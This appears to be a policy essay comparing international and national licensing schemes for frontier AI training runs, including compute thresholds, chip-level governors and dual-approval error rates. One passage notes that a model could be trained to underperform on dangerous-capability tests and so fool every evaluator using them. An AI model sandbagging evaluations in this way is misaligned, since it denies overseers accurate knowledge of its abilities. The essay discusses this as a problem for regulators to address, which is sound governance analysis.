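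It is less clear who could inspect and who could stop a training run. Institutions that must detect "rogue development" by states need a way to look inside those states, so national authorities can hardly be the only inspectors. But the international institutions would not necessarily have the right to halt a run that a national regulator has approved. The plan could work with or without that right, but a national license in Phase 1 would be final only without it.

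### Run A and Run B in each phase

Run A, at 5×10^23 FLOP, is one-twentieth of the size that requires a training license, so no official would have to approve it. The four prohibitions would still apply to the finished model. On the 10,000-chip cluster, the run would take place in a licensed data center, because that cluster's rated speed is a hundred times the threshold for a compute license, and the operator would know who the customer was. The company could avoid the compute license by using slightly fewer than a hundred H100s, but Run A would then take about four months.

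Run B needs a training license, a licensed data center and, later, application licenses for products that others build on the model. The regulator may approve the run. Miotti's 2023 treaty would have forbidden it, so the briefs are much more permissive about large runs, although Miotti led the work on both the treaty and the plan. The treaty is also stricter below 10^25 FLOP, because it would have had states regulate Run A before it began and ControlAI's briefs would not.

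| | Run A (5×10^23 FLOP) | Run B (5×10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0, with the briefs' figures | No training license; the data center needs a compute license | Lawful with a training license; the data center needs a compute license |
| Phase 1 | Probably as in Phase 0, unless the international limit is below 5×10^23 | National license if it falls below GUARD's line; otherwise only GUARD may train the model |
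| Phase 2 | Depends on what the new science shows | Depends on what the new science shows |

The Phase 2 row is empty because nobody can yet measure intelligence and predict it before training. The plan's twenty years are meant to give researchers time to learn how. A regulator could then rely less on FLOP as a substitute, allowing a large run that will produce a narrow tool and refusing a small one that will produce something broader.

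### Why national law comes first

*A Narrow Path* puts national licenses first partly because it calls for countries to act immediately, and a parliament can pass a law without waiting for another state. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, sent to the White House on 14 March 2025, estimated that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) was "potentially only 2-4 years away", which means between March 2027 and March 2029. A treaty that took nine years to negotiate, as START did, would miss that window. Few legislatures regulate a favored industry quickly either, but a single legislature has fewer parties to satisfy than a treaty negotiation.

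ControlAI also argues that a country protects itself by regulating its own developers. In its submission, it describes superintelligence as a threat to the United States "no matter who creates it" and says that building it endangers the builder from the first moment. If that is true, the United States loses nothing of value by refusing a license, because the company would have lost control of its creation anyway. The case for acting alone depends mostly on this claim. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence could control it will see the refusal as helping a rival.

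Even if the premise is true, it is a reason for a country not to build superintelligence, not a reason to slow down a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP that poses no such danger and earns a good deal of money. ControlAI answers that the specialized "tool" AI it wants to keep, from cancer research to defense, can deliver most of the benefits. Perhaps it can, but the companies that would need training licenses sell general-purpose models, and their customers seem to want them.

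The weak point of starting with national licenses is that Phase 0 is supposed to stop *anyone* from developing superintelligence for twenty years, but a national law binds only people within that nation's reach. An American statute could cover every data center in the United States and still leave a company free to rent chips elsewhere. The twenty-year goal therefore depends on every country with enough chips adopting Phase 0 at about the same time, which is the kind of coordination problem Phase 1 is meant to solve. A later red-team exercise from a Chinese perspective similarly criticized the plan for mostly passing over political enforcement and incentives. I think the plan is better understood as a claim about what the first countries should do while the others decide, in which case twenty years is far too confident.

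Even if every country adopted the plan, its rules for large data centers would become less effective if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. One reader called this the plan's primary weakness. ControlAI's board could lower the thresholds in response, but it would have to notice the progress in time.

### What the later documents kept and dropped

Every later document repeats the four conditions of Phase 0 almost word for word and keeps national licensing and the idea of an independent regulator. Much of the other content changes depending on the audience.

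| | General brief | British brief | American brief | White House submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The national AI safety institute, made independent | The institute, under the science ministry | New agency outside the Commerce Department | Same as the American brief |
| Training and compute lines | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s | Same | Same | Same |
| Loss of license, deletion, prosecution | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
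| International step | "Global safety standards" only | "Global safety standards" only | None | An international deal on American standards |

None of the four includes GUARD or any other international body with authority over licenses. The White House submission refers to *A Narrow Path* as ControlAI's comprehensive proposal, and David Kasten, one of the plan's four authors, signed the submission. The group had therefore not abandoned the larger plan, but it had stopped asking legislators for the international part.

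In the submission's section on "international deals", ControlAI recommends that, after the first national steps, the Trump administration persuade countries including China, France and the United Kingdom to accept American standards for reducing risk, impose equivalent regulations on their own companies and governments, and help pay for research and security. ControlAI calls this potentially "the biggest deal in human history".

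The deal differs from Phase 1 in substance as well as tone. A Narrow Path favored a coordinated solution and warned against one imposed by a single country, but under the deal one country writes the standard and the others adopt it. Each state would still license its own developers, with no joint laboratory above them and no common body to change the limits, so states would have to settle disputes over reckless licenses through ordinary diplomacy. This version was surely more palatable to American officials in 2025, but it did not persuade the administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains no licensing system.

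## National licenses checked from outside

*A Narrow Path* starts with national licenses and adds international institutions later. Three other designs also leave licensing or enforcement with the state, but they would bring in outside reviewers from the beginning. They differ mainly in whether the reviewers would examine a state's regulatory system, the model itself or the data centers where companies train it.

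### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization (IAIO) to handle jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would assess states, which would oversee companies and models themselves. The paper's twelve authors came from universities, policy institutes and Microsoft.

States first agree on minimum standards for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues expect the agreement to concentrate on threats to public safety, where governments that disagree about privacy still have much in common. Because the standards are only minimums, states can go on regulating everything else according to their own values.

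Each state then writes the standards into national law and has a regulator apply them. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposal would require a license to train models above 10^24 FLOP, and that cloud providers could refuse to serve a company without one. The national regulator decides each license application.

The IAIO then judges the state, which can fail, as Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them. An uncertified state would lose valuable trade with certified ones. The IAIO could also require each state to ban trade with uncertified states in its own law before certifying it. Sanctions often fail because each government waits for the others to impose them, but under this requirement a government that spared an offender would break its own law and risk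 losing its own certificate.

The scheme might not need a treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal is modeled partly on the International Organization for Standardization, which no treaty created but whose standards shape regulation. The IAIO could belong to the United Nations or be independent of governments. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set the milestones and states to agree on the structure within six months of the summit. The first AI safety summit, in November 2023, ended with a declaration, and the IAIO still does not exist.

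The scheme covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems that companies or agencies build under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues think military agreements will take longer and that civilian rules can serve as a testing ground. But a state that expected the IAIO to object to a commercial training run could put the run under its defense ministry, where the certificate would not apply.

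### How existing organizations audit states

Certification borrows from three organizations that check how well states regulate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency that sets air safety standards and audits the national authorities that license airlines. By January 2025 it had done this auditing in 187 countries, or 97 percent of its members. This shows that auditing nearly every state is possible, at least in an old industry where every government wants its planes to land abroad.

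Shipping has two layers of checks. The International Maritime Organization audits the states whose flags ships fly, and those states certify the ships. But owners can register a ship wherever the rules suit them, so the countries that ships visit also inspect individual ships and can detain unsafe ones. These inspections work because ships have to come into port, whereas a model can reach foreign users over the internet without passing anyone who could stop it.

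The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has a detailed procedure for states that fall short, which Uganda's financial intelligence authority describes (FIA, 2025). If evaluators find serious weaknesses in a state's defenses, the state has a year under observation. If problems remain, the FATF and the state draft an action plan, the state's leaders commit to finishing it on time, and the FATF puts the state on its "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains that a listed country has promised to fix its deficiencies swiftly and accepts closer monitoring while it does. The state reports its progress regularly, inspectors visit, and FATF members decide by consensus whether to take it off the list. Uganda was on the list from February 2020 to February 2024.

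A schedule like that would be very slow for AI. The company in the running example, with its 10,000 chips, could finish Run B three times during the observation year alone.

Consensus also makes it hard to judge the strongest members. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for hiding who really owns companies. The United States never went on the grey list, but Congress passed a law on the problem just over four years later, and the evaluation may well have helped. An AI organization's most important decisions would be about the United States and China. The FATF's record with its largest member suggests that such an organization would criticize either country in a report long before it withdrew a certificate.

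According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and others, all three organizations are moderately intrusive, checking that states adopt good rules and sometimes that they enforce them. The paper reports that some observers want more intrusive oversight for AI, including inspections of large data centers.

### A network of institutes with the power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have outsiders examine the model. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, published the full version in March 2025. The treaty would apply above a compute threshold, ideally to military and government projects as well as private ones, and would not exempt a joint laboratory.

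Above the threshold, government AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model during training, with access to its internal workings and at intervals the institutes approve. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management, because Scholefield and colleagues expect those audits to need less sensitive information. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold and decide how to count the computation.

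The authors describe the result as a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Under the detailed provisions, the institutes determine whether the risk is unacceptable, but the member states must then "ensure" that development stops, and they bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. The institutes could therefore oblige a state to halt a run but could not halt it themselves.

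The wording leaves a gap when the institutes are unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which would be the most common case. They "should be convinced" that it does not, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. A model they are unsure about therefore does not pass the first test, but the state is not obliged to stop it.

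Tests would often leave evaluators unsure whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A chatbot that answers biology questions well may still not help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade the public that a pause is justified, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Such a trial takes time, and the treaty does not require development to stop while it runs.

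The institutes may also demand a safety case showing that risk stays below a stated level. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping a reactor's yearly chance of core damage below one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model, so an institute that insisted on a number would have to accept a very rough estimate.

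### Whose finding counts

The provisions give no voting rule for the network, name no lead institute, and include no procedure for overriding a member. The British and Japanese institutes could therefore find an American model too dangerous while the American institute does not, with no rule to settle the disagreement. If the home institute's finding decides, training continues. If any single institute can trigger the pause, the United States must stop the run. Under a majority rule, the outcome would depend on which institutes belong to the network.

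Membership is a difficulty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists ten countries and the European Union's AI Office, but not China, in the international network of institutes that governments were then forming. The Existential Risk Observatory considers the treaty ineffective unless both the United States and China join. When the Observatory published its paper, China had no official national institute. Researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that shared an institute's work, so it would not have been obvious who should cast China's vote.

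The practical arrangements favor the home institute. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would need to recognize one another's results, because the most sensitive tests may be open only to the home institute. The British and Japanese institutes would then be judging a report by the American one, and could dispute its conclusion but hardly its measurements. A joint testing team would give them their own evidence. This is plausible between close allies, since the American and British institutes tested two models together in 2024, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

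On paper, the network could put a state in breach of the treaty by finding a risk that the state's own officials deny. Negotiators would still have to write the voting rule that determines whether it could do so over the objection of that state's institute. Even after such a finding, the company would go on training until its own government stopped it. The treaty leaves open whether an international body should inspect facilities, though the authors say inspections might reduce suspicion between states.

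### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that outsiders inspect the data centers. His paper describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades.

Belfield first proposes national regulation of the largest training runs, those above 10^26 FLOP. Companies would start by notifying the government of planned runs and would later have to submit risk assessments, perhaps as safety cases. Eventually the regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do with rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments. Regulators would also check data center security and, in time, decide whether a company could release a model. The proposal builds on an American reporting rule that Trump has since revoked, so in the United States even the notification step now needs a new legal basis.

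The second institution is an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. It would develop common standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help countries gain access to AI. Monitoring would start with checks on whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later, the agency could send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be working on an undeclared run. The challenge would not reveal the content of the work. On-site inspection would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, reached its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s.

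The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell advanced chips only to states that the agency finds compliant. Under the fourth, the American government, its allies and the leading companies would form a partnership that carries out frontier training runs itself. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter program. He ranks it against private and national projects on seven criteria and puts it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. In the fourth of its five phases, the partnership would absorb the remaining projects, leaving national regulators few commercial frontier runs to license.

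Belfield writes that the IAIO would monitor jurisdictions, while his agency would monitor projects, meaning companies and their computing clusters. He calls the difference a matter of degree. His agency would also judge states, since chip sales depend on its assessment of a country's regulations.

Critics had already challenged the IAEA comparison in 2023, and Belfield answers three objections. The first is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that they already share some security concerns and that tests of new models will supply evidence on the rest. That is fair, though the agency would then depend on test results that might also divide governments. The second objection is that AI is intangible software. He replies that a finished model is, but that training one takes a huge amount of equipment and electricity. He estimates that the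 largest run possible by 2030 would use five gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people. The third objection is that the IAEA has failed, and he cites a review that judges it remarkably successful. The second reply is the strongest, but it holds only as long as the most capable models need the largest clusters. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if that changed.

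### Run B under each design

The table divides the five licensing powers among the bodies in each design.

| Power | Jurisdictional certification | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | States agree on minimum standards | Safety institutes | National governments, with common standards from the agency |
| Deciding applications | National regulator | Safety institutes judge the risk; no voting rule | National regulator, in a later phase |
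| Inspecting | The organization audits the state; the state inspects the company | Institutes and private auditors, perhaps an international body | National regulator, later the agency too |
| Stopping a run | National regulator | Member states, after the institutes' finding | National regulator |
| Punishing | National law; the state may lose its certificate | Member states | National law; the state may lose access to chips |

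Under jurisdictional certification, Run B needs a national license because it uses fifty times the suggested threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The company applies in its home state, and its cloud provider can check that it has the license. The IAIO learns about the run, if at all, when it next audits the state. Run A uses half the threshold and needs no license.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty sets no compute threshold because the institutes would choose it. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union uses, would cover Run B but not Run A, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover neither. If Run B is covered, the interval between tests matters. The run takes about four months on the example cluster, so monthly tests would leave about 1.25×10^25 FLOP between one test and the next, two and a half times what Scher and colleagues estimate for the whole training of gpt-oss-120B.

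Belfield's plan sets a threshold twice the size of Run B, and he intends it to rise over time. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP would need a risk assessment and, in the later phases, approval from the national regulator. The company could start Run B without notifying anyone, even though this plan has the most intrusive inspectors. Officials or independent testers would examine the finished model before release, as they would with Run A.

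### What the inspectors would not see

The best reason to certify states is that foreigners would not need to handle a company's secrets. Anyone who copies a trained model's file has the model, and Trager and colleagues warn that states might use a monitoring organization to gain access to leading laboratories' technology. Under their scheme, unlike with an organization modeled on the IAEA, national regulators deal with the companies and the IAIO deals with the regulators. In the mildest form of audit, foreign officials would only read a state's licensing law and interview its regulator's staff.

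Concerns about trade secrets have blocked inspections before. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against the failed inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He would limit AI inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check a random sample of chips for tampering with their monitoring features.

Companies might also want the scheme, since a developer under strict rules at home has a reason to want its foreign competitors to face the same rules. Trager and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which American industry seems to have supported partly for that reason. Countries with small AI industries could borrow the IAIO's staff to monitor companies, which would cost less than training their own.

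The secrecy argument has limits. To check whether a regulator enforces its rules, an auditor has to open some of its files, and a file on a frontier model will contain test results that the company would rather keep private. An auditor who reads only statutes protects those secrets but cannot tell a careful regulator from a careless one with good laws. Keeping inspectors out also protects less if thieves can steal the secrets anyway. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal hackers or a disloyal employee.

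### One bad license

The main objection to certifying states is that a good regulatory system can still make a terrible decision. A regulator with excellent laws and experienced staff might refuse nine dangerous runs and approve the tenth. An audit would rightly rate the system highly, but the tenth run might cause a disaster. If the regulator favors its own country's companies, it may have approved that run deliberately.

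Aviation faces the same problem, and its auditors do examine individual permits. ICAO declares a "Significant Safety Concern" when a state lets a permit holder keep operating without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate safety risk. Thailand received this warning in June 2015 over how it certified airlines, and did not clear it until October 2017. The warning did not ground any aircraft, and other governments decided for themselves what to do about Thai airlines. An airline's permit covers thousands of future flights, so withdrawing it late still prevents harm, but withdrawing a training license after the run ends is too late to stop the model from being made.

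Trager and colleagues have a partial answer. National regulators are close to the companies, so they can respond to a violation faster than an international organization could, but this doesn't help when the regulator has made the mistake. The IAIO could also monitor companies directly for states that request it. That would help states that know their regulators are weak, which are the most likely to ask, but a state that is lenient on purpose will not ask. The remaining answer is deterrence. A government that could lose its certificate, and the trade that comes with it, has a strong reason to avoid a reckless approval if it expects the auditors to find out.

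The Conditional AI Safety Treaty handles this objection better, because the institutes would test each covered model and could find the tenth run dangerous while it was still under way. This would work only if the objecting institutes had the evidence and the votes, which the provisions do not guarantee. Belfield's agency could discover an undeclared run, but its remote monitoring hides the content of the computation, so it could not show that an approved run was a bad idea.

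The small number of frontier runs also weakens the case for auditing only the system. Aviation regulators oversee so many flights that auditors can judge them by their record. Belfield estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. A regulator that decides five or six cases a year builds up little record, and even a clean one is weak evidence about its next decision. But an international team could read five or six files in full before the runs began. This would take few resources, and the obstacle would again be secrecy, since the files would describe the most valuable models.

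## Approval at both levels, and rules that move with the risk

An audit of a national regulator usually comes too late to undo a bad license. The obvious remedy is dual approval, under which a company could start a training run only after both its national regulator and an international body had approved it.

None of the eleven drafts plainly requires approval at both levels. TAISC and the international phase of *A Narrow Path* do not make clear who would decide on a company's run, so negotiators could add dual approval to either. In Trager's and Belfield's plans, an international organization judges the state or monitors the company, but only the national regulator grants the license.

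Scher and colleagues come closest to requiring approval at both levels, because under their draft American and Chinese inspectors must both consent to a run above the monitoring threshold. But the two consents come from rival states, not two levels of government. One inspector represents the company's own government if the company is in California, but neither does if it is in Paris. France would still have some control, because each state must report its companies' runs before they begin, and France could decline to report a run it disliked. It could also pass its own licensing law, which would create dual approval in France even though the treaty doesn't mention it.

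### Aguirre's tiers

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a scheme that sounds more like dual approval than it is. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out many-step tasks without much human oversight. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for. An intelligent system matches human experts at the things it does best. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality.

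The rules for training become stricter as a system combines more of these properties. A developer needs no permission to train a system that is strong in one of them or none. If the system is strong in two, the developer must register with the national authority. If it is strong in all three, that authority must approve a safety and security plan before training. Nobody may exceed 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP/s when running the model, until governments agree internationally to lift the cap.

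A company therefore needs at most one approval to train a model, from its own state. At deployment, the national authorities "wherever the model can be used" must approve a safety case for a system strong in two properties, so selling such a model in thirty countries would require thirty approvals. These approvals protect each country's users, but only after the model exists.

The rules for training depend on properties that appear only during training. A company might register a model expecting it to have two of the three properties, then find halfway through training that it has acquired the third. Aguirre's table has no rule for that case. A sensible regulator would halt the run until it had approved a plan, so the company would have an incentive to understate its model's autonomy. The essay's main text is also stricter than the table. The text calls for quantitative guarantees of safety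 and controllability before the most capable systems are developed, whereas the table requires only an approved plan before development and doesn't require the guarantees until deployment.

### Licenses inside the chips

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through hardware. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that it could use to sign messages but that its owner could not extract. A remote "governor" would send the chip renewable licenses, and a chip without a current license would stop working.

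Smaller licenses let the governor follow a run more closely. If the governor licensed Run B in portions of 10^24 FLOP, the company would need fifty licenses, about one every 2.3 days on the 10,000-chip cluster. But like Belfield's remote checks, the scheme would not show the governor whether the model was becoming dangerous.

In Aguirre's example of how governments might introduce the scheme, the United States would first require a governor's regular permission for any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly a thousand H100s. After an international agreement, operators would report their computation to both a home agency and an international one, and later the chips would report to the international agency directly. That agency could change the cap after discussion with the member states. The main text mentions that international agencies could "potentially" review safety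 cases, but no run in the example has to wait for the agency's consent.

The chips could enforce dual approval if governments wanted it. By default, the company that sells the chips would be their governor, the party whose signed messages let them run. But Aguirre notes in *How to not build AGI*, the essay's policy chapter, that chips could instead wait for signed messages from a required number of governors. If a chip needed signatures from both a national and an international governor, a license would require both approvals, and a refusal by either would physically stop the chip from running.

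*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two similar locks that others have proposed. In Belfield's version, every party must cryptographically approve a large run. In the version from Petrie and others, all or most of a defined group of governments must approve a license to operate. These proposals also require approval from multiple governments, but not at both the national and international levels. The survey found no prototype of any such system in 2026. It lists unsolved problems, including who chooses the signatories, how to manage the keys, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

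How to treat a signatory's silence is a legal problem as much as an engineering one. If silence counts as consent, as it does after thirty days in MIRI's earlier draft, a signatory that responds too slowly loses its check on the run. If silence counts as refusal, any signatory can block a run without giving a reason, and when licenses come in small portions, a week-long office closure could leave 10,000 chips idle.

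### One authority at a time

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing who decides as the danger grows, as an alternative to requiring a second approval. The paper was published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In a framework convention, states agree on goals and procedures first and negotiate detailed obligations later in separate protocols, as they did with climate change. The licensing rules are in a proposed protocol on AI safety, which has four tiers.

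| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Who may permit the system |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No coordinated rules; each government regulates as it likes |
| Two | Manageable | A licensing authority, which could be national, following common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | An international council, and only for a joint laboratory |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody, until safety methods improve |

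The council, a political body, would set the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would assess which types of model belong in each tier and revise its assessments as the technology changed. An agency would write the common standards and accredit the national licensers. Where a country had no accredited licenser, the agency would issue licenses itself.

Each run needs only one license. The agency approves the licensing body but does not countersign its decisions. In the third tier, the council authorizes the laboratory's systems on the agency's recommendation, so two bodies take part in the decision, but both are international.

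Tier two could cover many people. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that "all entities" involved in developing or using a tier-two system need a license. Read literally, that includes a hospital whose doctors consult a tier-two chatbot. An authority could keep the burden small by granting users a license automatically, as ControlAI's plan does for most products that others build on a licensed model, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not suggest this.

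The scheme depends on placing each system in the right tier, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring risk are in their infancy. When scientists disagree, the researchers would have regulators act on the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range, which they expect would give developers a reason to improve the science. This rule could also push a large share of frontier models into the joint laboratory at first. If credible estimates for a new model range from manageable to unacceptable, the rule puts it in tier four, and no company may train it, even to find out which estimate was right.

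The scheme is attractive because states don't have to agree in advance about how dangerous AI will become. The paper considers two futures. In one, AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it, so national governments regulate most systems and few models, if any, go to the joint laboratory. In the other, AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it. Many of the most advanced systems would then be reserved for the laboratory, and even the laboratory would hold back from the largest training runs. The institutions are the same in both futures, but the number of models in each tier differs.

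### Run A and Run B

Aguirre's essay gives numbers, so we can say something definite about both runs. The Framework Convention gives no FLOP figures, so the result there depends on which of its two scenarios occurs.

| | Run A (5×10^23 FLOP) | Run B (5×10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Too small to register by size; approval only if the model is strong in all three properties | Must register by size; approval only if the model is strong in all three properties |
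| Framework Convention, slow progress and good control | Probably no common rules, or a license under common standards | Probably a license under common standards |
| Framework Convention, fast progress and poor control | Probably a license under common standards | Probably the joint laboratory only, or forbidden |

Run B uses a twentieth of the computation that Aguirre's cap allows, but it exceeds Aguirre's registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company must register it. Whether the company also needs approval depends on the model. By 2026, companies were training general models specifically to carry out long tasks alone, so a national authority could reasonably require an approved plan for Run B, and perhaps for Run A. The company would presumably argue that the model still needs supervision.

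On the 10,000-chip cluster, both runs would also depend on the chip governor, since the cluster's rated speed is ten times the threshold. The company could avoid the governor for Run A by using slightly under a thousand H100s, which would finish in about twelve days at half speed. Run B would take more than three years on that many chips. Aguirre's counting method closes another loophole. If a company trains a small model on text that a larger model has written, the larger model's training computation counts toward the total, so a model the size of Run A could be well above the registration threshold.

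### What a second signature buys

Requiring approval from two regulators can stop more dangerous runs, but it can also block more safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each regulator wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A dangerous run then gets both approvals 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A safe run gets both 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the two regulators block 19 percent of safe runs, compared with 10 percent for one regulator.

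If 100 companies applied and ten of the runs were dangerous, one regulator would on average approve two of the ten and block nine of the 90 safe runs. Two regulators would approve 0.4 dangerous runs and block about 17 safe ones. For each additional dangerous run stopped, the second regulator would block about five more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what "dangerous" means. If a dangerous run produces a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, five blocked safe runs are far too many. If it could produce a system that escapes human control, they are a very small loss, because a blocked company can try again later and the world can't undo the disaster.

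| Rule | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 10% |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Two must agree, second copies the first half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Two must agree, one fresh reapplication allowed | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Any two of three, independent errors | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The last two rows show two ways to reduce wrongful refusals. If a refused company can apply once more and both regulators judge the run afresh, requiring both to approve leads to fewer errors of both kinds than a single decision by one regulator. (One regulator that allowed a second attempt would approve 36 percent of dangerous runs.) Requiring approval from any two of three regulators, as under a majority rule like the one Petrie and others mention, also reduces both kinds of error compared with one regulator, and one signatory that fails to respond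 cannot block a run. But it removes the veto, which is the main reason to want dual approval.

These gains depend on the regulators making different mistakes, and there is good reason to think a national and an international body would, at least in part. A national regulator may approve an unsafe run because it favors its own country's company, and foreign officials without that loyalty can refuse it. But foreign officials may also refuse a safe run to hold back a competitor, and the national regulator's consent cannot override that refusal.

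*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares shared control of training runs to nuclear weapon locks, which guard against error and malice by opening only when several authorized people act. The comparison gives only limited support for dual approval. The paper calls shared control speculative and says only extreme scenarios may justify it. The decisions also differ, because the people who unlock a weapon have to confirm that an order is genuine, which has a clear answer, while two AI regulators would have to predict what a model will do.

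### When both regulators make the same mistake

Two regulators who read the same test report are likely to make the same mistakes. In the table's third row, the second regulator adopts the first one's verdict half the time, and the share of dangerous runs that get through rises from 4 to 12 percent. If it always adopts the first one's verdict, the second approval stops no additional dangerous runs.

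A second regulator that runs the same AI test as the first, even on its own computers, is likely to repeat the first one's errors. A company could train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, and the model would then fool every office that used the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that refuse to continue training once a model passes a capability limit, calls making evaluations robust against this "a very difficult open problem". The chips might be able to verify that nobody had trained the model to underperform, but this is hard to do without exposing the company's secrets.

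Shared pressure, by contrast, makes each regulator less reliable. During a race with a rival state, or after a company has spent a billion dollars on a data center, both regulators may lean toward approval. If each wrongly approves 40 percent of dangerous runs, and their errors are independent, 16 percent will get past both, which is only slightly better than one careful regulator would do alone.

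More troublingly, requiring a second approval may itself make regulators careless. A national official who knows that an international team will check the file may read it less closely, and the international team may assume that the national regulator, with its better access, has already found anything serious. In the invented example, one careful regulator wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous runs. Two regulators who each wrongly approve about 45 percent would together let through about as many, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. Dual approval is therefore no safer than one careful regulator if having a partner makes each regulator a little more than twice as likely to miss a danger.

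Aviation offers some evidence that a second authority is much more useful when it does not rely on the first. European authorities relied heavily on the American review of Boeing's 737 MAX before the plane entered service in 2017, and they stopped doing so only after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. The Chinese and European authorities then grounded the plane before the American one did, and Europe carried out its own review before letting it fly again in January 2021, about two months after the United States.

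A treaty could build in some of that distrust from the start. Each regulator could choose its own tests and record its verdict before seeing the other's. Both could then publish their reasons, so an official who had copied a report would risk embarrassment. This would cost more and would expose the company's secrets to two teams. It would be cheaper for the national regulator to check security and the international body to check for catastrophic abilities, but then only one office would examine each danger, and the multiplication that produced the 4 percent would no longer apply.

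The Framework Convention's tiers provide part of the same protection with only one approval. A company could train a model that belongs in the joint laboratory only if the scientific commission put it in too low a tier and a national licenser then approved it. If each body independently made its mistake 20 percent of the time, 4 percent of such models would be approved. But the commission assesses types of model, so a single misjudgment would send every training run of that type to national licensers, and the companies would have no reason to point it out.

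## An international body that authorizes or forbids: the MIRI treaty drafts

Cass-Beggs and colleagues' tiers leave most licenses with national authorities, at least while the risk stays manageable, whereas MIRI's two treaty drafts leave those authorities almost none. Under MIRI's drafts, a state reports its companies' medium-sized training runs, and international officials decide whether they go ahead. The drafts ban larger runs unless international officials grant an exception.

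MIRI published two drafts in 2025, one in September alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one by Scher and colleagues in November. The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) under a council of fifteen states. The November draft puts the United States and China in charge, and the abstract of a July 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues still describes a coalition led by those two countries. The September and November drafts share most of their articles, often word for word, and nearly all their numbers, but differ mainly in who decides.

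### How the rules fit together

Both drafts leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP alone, forbid those above 10^24 and require states to declare runs in between in advance. They also set a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training, meant for models that already exist. MIRI counted 50 to 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and the weights of many were already public. It saw no way to stop people from using those models, but thought a treaty could prevent large modifications to them.

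The September draft is unclear about whether the middle band involves a license. MIRI's notes describe the band as "reporting but not approval", but the article lets ISIA deny a run and treats thirty days of silence as approval, so ISIA does decide. The only ground for denial that the article names is a state's failure to give ISIA's staff enough access to the training data. ISIA can also pause training, for single runs or whole classes of them.

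In the November draft, a run needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors, who check that its code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. An unlisted method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research, so the review also helps enforce the research ban.

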